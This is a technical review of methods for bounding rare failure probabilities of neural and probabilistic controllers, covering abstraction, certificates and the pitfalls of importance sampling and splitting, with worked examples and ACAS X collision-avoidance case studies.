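pᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} e^(xⱼ − xᵢ)).

This rises with xᵢ and falls with every other output. The highest possible value therefore combines the upper bound for action i with the lower bounds for the others, and the lowest does the reverse:

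1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} e^(uⱼ − lᵢ)) ≤ pᵢ ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} e^(lⱼ − uᵢ)).

Suppose the output for braking lies between 2 and 3 and the output for accelerating lies between 0 and 1. The probability of braking is then between 0.73 and 0.95, and the probability of accelerating is between 0.05 and 0.27.

Next, the method applies each action to the whole region and encloses the result in a new polyhedron, which becomes another abstract state. After k rounds, this produces an interval MDP like those learned from samples in statistical model checking, except that its probability ranges are proven.

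A model checker solves it with value iteration, again using the worst values in the ranges. If the bound for the remaining steps is 0.01 after braking and 0.2 after accelerating, the worst choice is to accelerate with probability 0.27, which gives

0.73 · 0.01 + 0.27 · 0.2 ≈ 0.061.

Bacci and Parker's main theorem is that this number is never below the true failure probability of any state in the region. They prove it by induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, the bound is 1 for every region that touches an unsafe state, so it is high enough. From a state s with k steps left, the true failure probability is the average over the actions of the failure probability at the next state. Every next state lies inside one of the new polyhedra, whose bound is correct for k − 1 steps by the induction hypothesis, so replacing the state's probability with that bound cannot lower the average.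 The policy's action probabilities in s lie within the ranges, so choosing the worst ones in the ranges cannot lower it either.

Large regions give loose ranges and therefore loose bounds. The method splits these regions, using an entropy measure to decide where to cut, and recalculates. Smaller regions have narrower ranges, but there are more of them, and each one needs its own solver calls.

### How tight the bounds are

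Bacci and Parker tested networks with two small hidden layers over horizons of 6 to 20 steps. For adaptive cruise control, where a car has to keep a safe distance from the one ahead, the upper bounds on the probability of failing within 7 steps ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the settings. The lowest is 31,000 times one in a million. The twentyfold spread suggests that the higher bounds come more from the abstraction than from unsafe driving, but we can't tell from an upper bound alone how much of the bound is real risk.

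Softmax policies also make very small probability limits hard to prove, because they give every action a positive probability. To prove that a bad action's probability is at most one in a million throughout a region, the solver has to show that the action's logit is always at least about 13.8 below another action's, since e^13.8 is about a million. With several other actions, the gap can be slightly smaller. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a gap.

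An earlier method, MOSAIC, avoids the ranges by assuming a deterministic policy. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider controllers whose hardware sometimes fails, so that an action happens twice with probability 0.2. The fault probability is the same in every state, so the abstraction is an ordinary MDP. MOSAIC must still determine which action the network picks in each part of the state space. It starts with a box of states and calculates bounds on the network's outputs over the box. If the bounds show that the network always or never picks a given action there, MOSAIC leaves the box whole. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and checks each half.

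MOSAIC was tested on balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, both over 7 steps and with networks of three 64-neuron layers. The pendulum model grew to about 225,000 abstract states after 50 rounds of refinement and took about 50 minutes. The cart model had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region the bound was exactly zero, which meets any limit. A nonzero bound can't be below 0.2⁷, about 13 in a million, because every sequence of seven actions and faults has at least that probability.

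Another approach is to train the policy so that it is easy to verify. *Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, trains the network on a finite set of abstract states, or regions, instead of exact positions and speeds. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), extends this idea to stochastic policies. The network receives the same input everywhere in a region, so it gives the same action probabilities there. One query to the network therefore replaces the mixed-integer programs and gives single numbers instead of ranges. The verifier also reuses these regions as its abstract states, which keeps their number down. Yang and colleagues report tighter upper bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method, with less computation.

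The regions still move and spread out as the environment responds, so the successor of a region can overlap several others. The designer also has to choose how fine the regions should be. With coarse regions, the policy can't distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one nearby, while fine regions bring back the state-space explosion. The method also can't verify an existing policy trained in the usual way.

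### Abstraction without a time limit

All these methods stop after a fixed number of steps. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead bounds the probability of ever failing, for deterministic neural policies in systems whose states are lists of whole numbers. It groups states by predicates, which are linear conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. States that satisfy exactly the same predicates form one abstract state.

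The algorithm starts with a single predicate, whether a state is unsafe. If the abstract failure probability is above the limit, the algorithm collects the paths responsible and checks whether the real system can follow them all from one starting state under the network's actual choices. If the real system can, the policy is unsafe. If not, the algorithm adds predicates that rule out the mismatch. Because the number of states is finite, the algorithm eventually gives the right answer, though it may first have to split the groups into single states.

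The experiments covered 32 combinations of planning task and policy, using neural networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The algorithm finished in 16 cases within the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In ten of those, the failure probability from the worst starting state was at least 0.95. The lowest failure probability among the finished cases was between 0.17 and 0.19, for a policy that stacks four blocks, and took about two hours to compute. In several unfinished cases, the algorithm had only narrowed the probability to between 0.1 and 1. Its default target is an interval 0.05 wide, which is far too wide to verify a limit of one in a million.

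Existing model checkers did even worse. Vinzent and colleagues gave the same problems to Storm, PRISM and three other tools. The test included a tool that uses partial exploration and several configurations that use decision diagrams. Only Storm solved any of the 32 cases, and it solved just one. These tools had to treat the neurons as part of the model, so the test doesn't show how they would perform if they queried the network from outside, as COOL-MC does. There is little other research on neural policies in probabilistic systems, and some of it, such as an aircraft study by Katz and colleagues, covers a single application.

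### Supermartingale and barrier certificates

A certificate can prove a bound without an abstract model. The hand-checked certificate for the escalation chain listed one number per state. For continuous states, a formula or a neural network can replace the list.

Let V assign every state a nonnegative number. Suppose that V is at most 1 in every starting state, is at least c in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next until it reaches c. If we stop each run when V reaches c or after n steps, whichever comes first, the average of V at that point is at most 1. As in the derivation of the Okamoto bound, a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 reaches c with probability at most 1/c, so the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1/c. The bound doesn't depend on n, so it also holds for runs of any length. A quantity that never rises on average is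 called a supermartingale. For the escalation chain, the hand-checked certificate multiplied by 531,441 meets these conditions on V, with c = 531,441.

A barrier certificate applies the same argument to a function B that is at least 1 in every unsafe state, so the bound is B(start), the value of B at the start. One version allows B to rise by up to a small amount d per step on average. After k steps the average value of B is at most B(start) + d · k, which is also an upper bound on the chance of failing within k steps. A function that meets this weaker condition is easier to find, but the bound gets worse with every step.

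If V must also fall by some fixed amount on average wherever the run has not yet reached its goal, it becomes a reach-avoid certificate, which proves that the system reaches its goal without failing first with probability at least 1 − 1/c. V can't go below 0, so it can't keep falling forever, and the run must end either at the goal or with V at c.

### Neural certificates

*VeRecycle* (2025) points out that such functions are hard to construct by hand for nonlinear systems or neural policies. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a second neural network to serve as V. A learner adjusts this network, and a verifier tries to prove that the network meets the conditions everywhere. If the proof fails, the verifier either divides the state space more finely or returns the states where the conditions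 fail, and the learner trains on those.

The verifier can't check infinitely many states, so it divides the space into small cells. At the centre of each cell, it calculates an upper bound on the average next value of V and checks that this bound is below the current value by more than a safety margin. The margin is the size of the cell times a bound on how steeply the values can change, known as a Lipschitz constant, so steeper functions need smaller cells.

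A strict limit on the failure probability makes V very steep. If the limit is one in a million, V has to rise from 1 in the starting states to 1,000,000 in the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to output the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They prove a corresponding condition for the cells, so verification never requires the steepness of V itself. In their example with a required success probability of 99.99%, the cells can be more than 60 times wider in each dimension. They also found a fast way to calculate tighter Lipschitz constants.

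On four tasks with two-dimensional states, including a pendulum and a collision-avoidance problem, they proved a success probability of 99.9999% for policies with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Average times ranged from 42 seconds to about 3 minutes. Their version of the earlier method proved no more than 80% on the pendulum and collision tasks. The new results bound the failure probability of neural controllers at one in a million with no time limit, which the region-based methods were far from doing. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, though, because Bacci and Parker's cruise-control policy chooses its actions at random, while these policies are deterministic and the randomness comes from noise in the environment.

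Dividing the state space into cells brings back state-space explosion. Halving the cell width doubles the number of cells in one dimension but multiplies it by 16 in four. With three-dimensional states, the method proved a bound of 99.9999% for one task in about 8 minutes, but only 99.99% for a planar robot. In a preliminary test with four dimensions, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in 5 of 10 attempts. The cart-and-pole task already has four dimensions, and a walking robot has many more.

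The learner also changes the policy while it searches for a certificate, so the proof applies to the adjusted policy. Someone who needs a bound for a finished controller may not get one. The proof requires a known formula for how the environment responds and a known distribution for the noise. If either changes, the certificate may no longer be valid, and *VeRecycle* looks for guarantees that can still be recovered from it.

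## How wrong a rare-event estimate can be

Rare-event simulation avoids state-space explosion, but it can produce an estimate of the failure probability that is far too low, with a narrow confidence interval and no visible sign of error. This can happen even if the estimator is unbiased, because an unbiased estimator is correct only on average over all the estimates it might produce, and a tester usually sees just one.

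### A hidden jump

Suppose the escalation chain can also fail by jumping straight from level 1 to level 7. The jump has probability 0.00001 on each visit to level 1, and the probability of moving down from level 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.89999. A run visits level 1 about 1.11 times on average, so the jump adds about 11.1 in a million to the failure probability, which rises from 1.67 to about 12.8 in a million. About 87% of catastrophes now happen through the jump.

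A tester who doesn't know this uses the same proposal as before, with probability 0.9 of moving up and about 0.1 of moving down, and leaves the jump at its original probability. The chance that any of 48 runs jumps is then about 1 in 1,900, and if none does, the results look exactly like those for the original chain. With 43 failing runs, the tester again gets an interval from 1.46 to 1.82 in a million, although the true value is seven times the upper end of that interval.

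For the original chain that interval was sound, because every failing run had the same weight, 1/531,441. A run that jumps has a weight of 1, because the jump is equally likely in the original model and in the proposal, and any climbing and falling back beforehand cancels out. One jump among 48 runs therefore pushes the estimate above 1/48, or 2%, which is about 1,600 times too high. These rare overestimates are what keeps the estimator unbiased:

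0.99947 · 0.00000167 + 0.00053 · 0.0208 ≈ 0.0000128.

Unbiasedness gives a lower bound on the failure probability, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. By Markov's inequality, which also underlies the Okamoto bound, an estimate that is never negative and averages p reaches 20p with probability at most 1/20. A twentieth of the estimate is therefore a sound 95% lower bound, whatever the proposal distribution. Unbiasedness gives no similar upper bound, because an estimator can be far too low nearly every time and still average p if it is high enough once in 1,900 times.

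More runs would eventually reveal the jump, but it appears only once in 90,000 runs. With this proposal, the tester would need about 26 million runs to estimate the failure probability to within 10%, only slightly fewer than the 30 million needed with plain sampling.

### How a proposal comes to miss failures

The jump is an example of under-coverage, in which the proposal gives too little probability to part of the failure region. Under-coverage can be much worse than it is in the chain. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) analyses a system that fails if a normally distributed disturbance is very high or very low, with a proposal centred on the high threshold only. With thresholds of 5 and −4.5 standard deviations, the true failure probability is 3.7 in a million, almost all of it from the low side, but the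 estimate settles at 0.29 in a million. The proposal produces a value below −4.5 about once in 10²¹ samples, and such a sample would have a weight of at least 10¹⁵. Arief and colleagues prove that in this kind of problem the error estimated from the sample also stays small, so the estimate appears to have converged.

Standard methods showed the same fault. In a two-dimensional problem with two groups of likely failures, the cross-entropy method with a single bell-shaped proposal found only one group. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A proposal made of two bell curves did well, but the tester has to know that two are needed. In five dimensions, where the system failed if the disturbance was large in any direction, even mixtures of 25 to 75 bell curves gave estimates that were too low.

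A learned proposal depends on the failures it learned from, and searches can keep finding the same ones. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. None of the 2,000 plain runs produced a collision. Adaptive stress testing, the reinforcement-learning search described earlier, caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but its failures tended to follow a single pattern, a fault known as mode collapse. An analysis of the errors it used found only three clusters.

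Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its samples, draws new samples from the model, and repeats. Only 3.1% of runs (nine) ended in collisions, but these were more varied than the ones from adaptive stress testing and much more likely under the assumed sensor errors. If runs were sampled from a proposal fitted to the adaptive stress testing failures, the truck would probably crash almost every time, yet the estimated collision probability would still be close to zero because those failures are so improbable. Neither search estimates a probability, so the only bound available from the study comes from the plain runs. By the 3/n rule, they put the collision probability below about 0.15% for that scenario and error model.

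### How many runs would be enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the required number of runs is roughly e^D, where D is the distance that the cross-entropy method minimises, between the original distribution restricted to failures and the proposal. For the chain with the jump, e^D is about 14,000, but after that many runs there is still an 86% chance that none has jumped. The rule works well when the log-weights of true failures are close together. Their theorem includes a correction for the spread, and the correction is large here because a jump has 531,441 times the weight of a climb.

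Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the rule with an exact condition. Imagine drawing a run from the true failures, in the proportions in which they really occur, and calculating its weight under the proposal. As failures become rarer, the ratio of the estimate to the true value p converges to 1 if and only if

weight / (number of runs · p)

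shrinks to zero for nearly all such runs. In other words, no typical failure may be able to move the estimate much by itself. In the chain, a typical failure is a jump with weight 1, so the number of runs has to be far above 1/p, or 78,000. Beh and colleagues also prove that a large number of failures in the sample is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. The 43 failures in the example were all of the less common kind.

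In one worked example, importance sampling does very well. The system fails if a weighted sum of normally distributed disturbances exceeds a high threshold, and with the best normal proposal distribution, the number of runs needed barely grows as the threshold rises. But in practice the program has to learn which direction leads to failure. If the error in the learned direction doesn't shrink as failures become rarer, D grows without limit.

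A tester cannot use either result to decide when to stop, because both require knowledge of the failures the test is supposed to find. Chatterjee and Diaconis make this point about their own theorem.

### What the warning signs miss

Testers usually judge an estimate by a variance calculated from the same runs. If those runs miss the failures with large weights, both the estimate and the variance come out too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this problem is general. For any tolerance, there is a number of runs after which the estimated variance is very probably below it, however slowly the true error shrinks. That number is too large for the theorem to matter in practice, but they also give a practical example. They drew the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweighted it to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The correct answer was 1. The estimated standard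 deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples, even where the actual error was large.

The effective sample size, which He and colleagues calculated for their robot arm, measures how evenly the weights are spread. A low value indicates weight degeneracy, where a few runs have nearly all the weight. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives an example for the part of a normal distribution more than five standard deviations above the mean. The effective sample size is close to the actual sample size with a good proposal and tiny with a poor one.

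The effective sample size can't detect a region that no run has reached. The 43 failing runs in the chain have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 43, the highest possible. If a run does jump, it drops to about 1. This drop appears only in the one sample out of 1,900 that contains the missing failure. The formula is also only a rule of thumb for how even the weights are. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces its derivation and concludes that it depends on too many assumptions to be a reasonable approximation of what it is supposed to measure.

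Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate if this average is below, say, 1%. In their coin example, this test worked better than the variance. They also give a counterexample with the same structure as the hidden jump, in which one outcome has half of the true probability but the proposal almost never produces it. In the chain, 200 runs would normally be enough to pass the 1% test, although the chance that any of them had jumped would be only 0.2%.

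### Bounded relative error

Bounded relative error is a property of a proposal, and an analyst proves it from the model instead of estimating it from the runs. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) define it in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* for a family of problems in which failure becomes ever rarer. A proposal has the property if the standard deviation of a single weighted run, divided by the true failure probability, stays below a fixed number throughout the family. The number of runs needed for a given precision is then bounded too.

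For the original chain, the ratio is 0.35 however many levels we add, which is why 48 runs were enough for both the seven-level and the ten-level version. With the jump, the ratio is 261, and it would grow if jumps and climbs became rarer together. An analyst can therefore use the property to detect the jump, but only if they already know that the jump exists, because the ratio estimated from 48 runs in which no jump occurred would still be about 0.35.

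An analyst who can prove an actual number for the ratio gets a guarantee for any finite sample. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an average of n runs is wrong by more than a fraction ε of the true value is at most

ratio² / (n · ε²).

For the original chain, guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the truth with probability 95% takes 250 runs, compared with 48 under the normal approximation.

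Bai and colleagues think that the usual variance-based criteria are often too strict. Suppose the hidden jump had a probability of one in a hundred million instead of one in a hundred thousand. It would then contribute less than 1% of the failure probability, so an estimate that missed it would be almost right. Yet the ratio would still be about 63, because a jump would have an enormous weight if it occurred. Bai and colleagues prove that for a broad class of problems it is enough to aim the proposal at the single most likely kind of failure, as long as the number of runs is moderate. This matters in high dimensions, where finding every kind of failure can take too much computation.

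I find the theorem convincing but of limited use for a safety bound.

Forty-eight runs would look the same whether the jump had a probability of one in a hundred million or one in a hundred thousand, but the jump is safe to ignore only at the lower probability. Bai and colleagues themselves recommend the stricter criteria wherever an analyst can find all the important kinds of failure.

### Splitting and its family trees

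Importance splitting has no weights that could become extremely large, but a misleading importance function has much the same effect. In the chain with the jump, the level is a poor guide to danger because most catastrophes start from level 1. With 1,000 runs in each of the six stages, there is a 94% chance that no run jumps, and the estimate is then about 1.67 in a million, as before.

If one of the 1,000 runs in the first stage does jump, it counts as having passed every level, and the program copies it repeatedly. By the last stage, nearly all the runs are copies of that one. The estimate is then about 1,000 in a million, some 80 times too high. The usual formula gives a standard error of only 15% because it treats the runs in each stage as independent, even though here they share a single ancestor.

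Splitting can be unbiased too, but that again means only that its estimates are right on average. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) reports simulations of a particle moving between several wells. The average number of splitting rounds, a measure of the probability's logarithm, appeared to stay biased however many copies the program used. With the ideal importance function, the variance stayed close to its theoretical value. In experiments by Arief and colleagues, adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

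Repeating the whole algorithm independently is a good remedy for the dependence. Each repetition counts as one observation, so the spread between repetitions reflects the shared ancestors. Jegourel and colleagues measured accuracy this way, using 100 repeated estimates for each method. On a model with about 10¹⁸ states, averaging five parallel instances reduced the standard deviation from 0.77 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.28 × 10⁻⁶. But repetitions that all use the same importance function or proposal can all miss the same failures. If a tester repeated the 48-run importance sampling experiment 100 times, there would be a 95% chance that all 100 estimates would agree closely and be far too low. An interval based on the spread between repetitions has no guarantee when the number of repetitions is finite.

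### Mixing in the original distribution

A defensive mixture limits the size of the weights, which makes a finite-sample guarantee possible. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues derive one in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. A viable initial set is a set of starting conditions from which a system is supposed to meet its specification. Engineers often calculate this set from a simplified model, and the aim is to bound the probability that a random start in the set leads to failure under a more realistic model.

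Let W be the largest possible weight, which is 1 divided by the share of samples that come from the original distribution. Write Z for the average weight, counting safe runs as 0, V for the sample variance of these values, and N for the number of runs. Then, with probability at least 1 − β,

failure probability ≤ Z + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + W · 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

This holds for every N, no matter how badly the rest of the proposal fits, provided that the final runs are independent of the runs used to design the proposal. The last term covers failures that the sample may have missed, and it doesn't shrink when the sample variance is misleadingly small.

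Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a car that must brake in time and on a small drone that must stay within a range of heights. Their learned failure region for the drone missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because 85% of the samples came from the original distribution. With a million runs and β set to one in a million, their upper bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The true value was about 1.37%.

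Those failures are not rare, and the advantage disappears for failures that are. At 95% confidence the last term is about 8.6 · W/N, so proving a limit of one in a million takes more than 8.6 million runs. Plain sampling can prove the same limit with 3 million runs if none fails. A sharper inequality would reduce the 8.6, but no formula can do better than plain sampling for every system. For any proposal, some runs are at least as likely under the original model as under the proposal, and all the failures might be among them. To do better, the tester needs to know something about where failures can and cannot occur.

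### Proving that the proposal covers the failures

If we can prove a limit on the weight of any failing run, the inequality holds with that limit in place of W, because safe runs count as 0 whatever their weight.

Suppose an analyst reads the chain's transition rules and finds the jump. A better proposal moves up from level 1 with probability 0.9 and jumps with probability 0.1, and elsewhere uses the swapped probabilities. Every jump now has weight 0.00001/0.1 = 1/10,000 and every climb has weight 1/531,441, so W is 1/10,000. The table compares typical upper bounds from 2,200 runs, at 95% confidence, when the true value is 12.8 in a million:

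| Method | Upper bound (in a million) | Guaranteed for a finite sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped proposal, jump overlooked, normal interval | 1.7 | No |
| Plain sampling, no failures seen | 1,360 | Yes |
| Half swapped proposal, half original distribution | 7,800 | Yes |
| Proposal that covers the jump | 15 | Yes, if the limit on the weights is correct |

Mixing turns a false bound into one that is true but too loose to be useful. The proof of coverage makes the bound both true and tight, but it requires access to the model's transitions, and anyone with that access could calculate the exact answer for the eight-state chain. Such a proof is most useful for models that are too large to explore but regular enough for an analyst to prove a limit on the weights. For a black-box simulator, there is usually nothing to base the proof on.

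### Estimators that err upwards

Arief and colleagues replace the unknown failure region with a larger region that certainly contains it, and estimate the larger region's probability. Their method assumes that failures are monotone, meaning that if a set of disturbances causes a failure, making any of them more extreme also causes a failure. A single safe test then proves that every milder combination is safe too. After a first round of tests, the method trains a neural network to separate safe from unsafe disturbances. It then shifts the network's threshold until everything classified as safe has been proven safe in this way, and counts everything else as failure.

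The method then finds the most likely points of this larger region, using the same kind of mixed-integer programming that Bacci and Parker apply to neural policies. It builds a proposal distribution with one component for each point. In a random-walk example, its estimates were up to 2.5 times the true probability. In the two-dimensional problem, where the cross-entropy method's estimate had been 50% too low, its estimates stayed above the true probability.

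If the assumption is true, the larger region contains every failure, however many tests have been run. The estimate of its probability still has sampling error. The paper's certificate accounts for this error only through how the number of runs must grow as failures become rarer, so it doesn't give a sufficient number of runs for a particular system. However, the proposal's construction also limits the weights, so a tester could put that limit into the inequality above to get a finite-sample bound.

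The result then depends on monotonicity, which the hidden jump violates, because a run can fail from level 1 while others recover from level 5. Arief and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated car following another, with 15 random changes in the leading driver's behaviour. They estimate that checking a crash rate of one in a hundred million would take about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months of plain sampling. Their evidence for monotonicity here is a set of plots that vary two of the 15 changes at a time, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

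## The methods compared on the same systems

The comparison is clearest when more than one method has been applied to the same system, as has happened several times in aircraft collision avoidance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots to climb, descend or turn when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, which follows hand-written rules. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP and calculated the expected cost of each advisory in every state. The system stores these costs in a large lookup table and gives the advisory with the lowest cost.

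The failure of interest is a near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. By one estimate, fewer than one in ten near-collisions would be actual collisions.

### A neural policy checked cell by cell

Neural networks can replace the lookup table and need only about a thousandth of the storage. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) verified a set of such networks for an open-source system loosely modelled on ACAS X. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Its four inputs are the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, their two vertical speeds, and the time until they are too close horizontally. It outputs a score for each of nine advisories.

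The environment model advances one second at a time. The other aircraft (the intruder) accelerates upwards, accelerates downwards or keeps its vertical speed, each with probability one third. The pilot responds to an advisory one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

The method first divides the states into cells. For each cell, a network verifier called ReluVal finds every advisory that the network might give inside it. If there is more than one, the program splits the cell, down to a minimum size. The program first queries the network at the cell's corners, which saves many calls to the verifier because a cell needs splitting anyway if the network gives different advisories at its corners. On the full problem this step took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

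Value iteration then runs on the cells, assuming the worst possible advisory in each cell and, for each random outcome, the worst cell the aircraft could move to, so that the bound stays sound. An encounter lasts at most 40 steps because the countdown falls by one each second, so value iteration can't stop too early here. Where the possible next cells have very different failure probabilities, the program splits the original cell again.

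Katz and colleagues first tested this on a reduced model in which the intruder descends at a constant 90 feet per second. The table gives the highest bound across all starting cells 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.

| Extra splitting during value iteration | Cells | Time (seconds) | Bound on near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Landing cells differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
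| Landing cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Landing cells differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| The same, and where possible advisories differ in risk | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

In the first row, the cells follow the boundaries between advisories closely, so the network's behaviour is known precisely, but the bound is still useless because the worst-case landings add up over 40 steps. Splitting according to the landing cells removed most of the excess. The last refinement lowered the bound by only 12% and took four times as long. Even so, a uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million cells.

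For the full model, the bound was 0.0605 after about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst starting state, both aircraft are descending steeply and the intruder is about 660 feet below the other aircraft. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound was 0.0473. More computing would probably lower these bounds, but the true probability may well be far above one in a million because the modelled pilot moves the wrong way one second in five.

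### What the three figures guarantee

Katz and colleagues compared their bound with two other calculations. They simulated 1,000 encounters from each of a set of starting points and used ordinary model checking on the lookup table that the networks imitate. All three methods found danger in the same parts of the state space. The bound was never below the other two figures, and its curve stayed close to theirs.

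The bound of 0.0605 applies to the networks themselves and to every starting state 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, including states that nobody simulated. It depends on assumptions in the environment model, such as the pilot's 20% error rate.

The simulations can give a statistical guarantee for a single starting point, so Katz and colleagues go too far when they write that the simulations can't provide any formal guarantee. If 20 of 1,000 runs from one point ended in a near-collision, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a near-collision from that point would be 1.2% to 3.1%. But the interval would not apply to a start a few feet higher, and no finite number of starting points covers a continuous range. Drawing the starts at random would give a guarantee for the average start but not for the worst one.

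The lookup-table figure gives the weakest guarantee. It describes the table's policy rather than the network's, and because the calculation interpolates between table entries, the figure could be too low even for the table. It is still a useful check on the other two, since a network bound far above it would mean either that the network approximated the table poorly or that the cells were too coarse. The cell-by-cell method also exposed an error in how the networks had been generated, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

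### One controller, calculated and simulated

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied two methods to an early ACAS X lookup table and published both sets of numbers. In their model, a pilot who has received a new advisory starts to follow it with probability one sixth each second, and meanwhile moves at random. They averaged over encounters chosen to make a collision likely.

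| Method | Size | Probability of near-collision (per 10,000 encounters) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model checking, coarse grid | 36 million states | 4.85 |
| Exact model checking, fine grid | 1.07 billion states | 2.90 |
| Simulation, 95% interval | 38.8 million runs | 2.48 to 2.58 |

The two exact results are for the same controller, but the coarse-grid result is 67% higher than the fine-grid one. Model checking has no sampling error, but here it solves a gridded approximation of the system, which introduces a different error. The simulation needs no grid. The fine-grid result is about 15% above the midpoint of the simulation's interval, and the coarse-grid result is almost double that midpoint.

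Both grid results are conservative, but the method doesn't guarantee this. When an aircraft's state falls between grid points, the model splits the probability among the neighbouring points, whereas Katz and colleagues take the worst cell. The grid model also replaces the bell-shaped distribution of random accelerations with a few fixed values, the largest of which is 5.2 feet per second squared. About 8% of accelerations in the original distribution are larger than that in magnitude. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou say only that the results suggest a coarse grid is conservative.

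A billion states is well beyond the usual limits of exact model checking. PRISM could load a simplified version of the model but had not finished preparing it for analysis after ten minutes, when the researchers stopped it. They then wrote their own program. In the countdown, the values at 20 seconds depend only on those at 19 seconds, so the program keeps one second's values in memory instead of all 40. It also recalculates transition probabilities when it needs them instead of storing them. Using twelve processor cores made the program about nine times faster.

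Exact model checking did best on a rarer event, a near-collision. The highest probability of one from any starting state was 6.9 in 10,000, which fell to 2.3 in 100 million if the pilot always follows advisories immediately. Plain simulation would need about 17 billion runs with such a pilot to estimate the lower figure to within 10%. The model checker could also produce typical examples of near-collisions, including one in which the intruder climbs and then descends at the wrong moments.

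Changing the assumption about the pilot alters the answer by a factor of 30,000, compared with a factor of less than two for changing the method.

Despite these successes, von Essen and Giannakopoulou recommend simulation for the final comparison between controllers. One of their new controllers beat the original on every criterion on the coarse grid, but on the fine grid it gave slightly more alerts and reversed its advice slightly more often. It still had fewer near-collisions than the original on both grids and in simulation.

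### Searching for near-collisions

Adaptive stress testing gives a different kind of result for the same family of systems. Lee used it on prototypes of ACAS X and found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain simulation found no near-collisions in the same computing time as adaptive stress testing.

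The search found a fault in how three aircraft coordinate. Each pair agrees which should climb and which should descend, but in rare cases all three receive contradictory instructions and none gets out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. The 18% and 25% are success rates of the search, not failure probabilities. The probability density that Lee gives for each run, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, also doesn't measure how often near-collisions happen.

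One experiment allows a direct comparison between searching and estimating. Lee searched 2,700 encounters for runs in which ACAS X fails but TCAS doesn't, then for runs in which TCAS fails but ACAS X doesn't. Lee also reports that MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated about 6 million encounters with the same software versions and statistical model of air traffic.

| Measure | ACAS X | TCAS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
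| Failing runs found by the search | 28 | 39 | 1.4 |
| Encounters that those runs came from | 10 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Near-collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters | 1.74 | 2.18 | 1.25 |

ACAS X does better on all three measures, but we can't tell from the search how much better, because the ratio depends on whether we count runs or encounters.

The search also depends on what the simulator allows to vary. Lee's simulated pilots always obey a first advisory after exactly five seconds, so the search could not find near-collisions caused by pilots who respond much later or never. But von Essen and Giannakopoulou's calculation suggests that slow responses cause most near-collisions.

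The choice of encounters matters as much for simulation. With the same version of ACAS X, the near-collision probability varied more than 100-fold across three sets of encounters: 1.74 in 10,000 on the set above, 3.63 in 10,000 on a set of 75 million encounters, and 190 in 10,000 on a third set.

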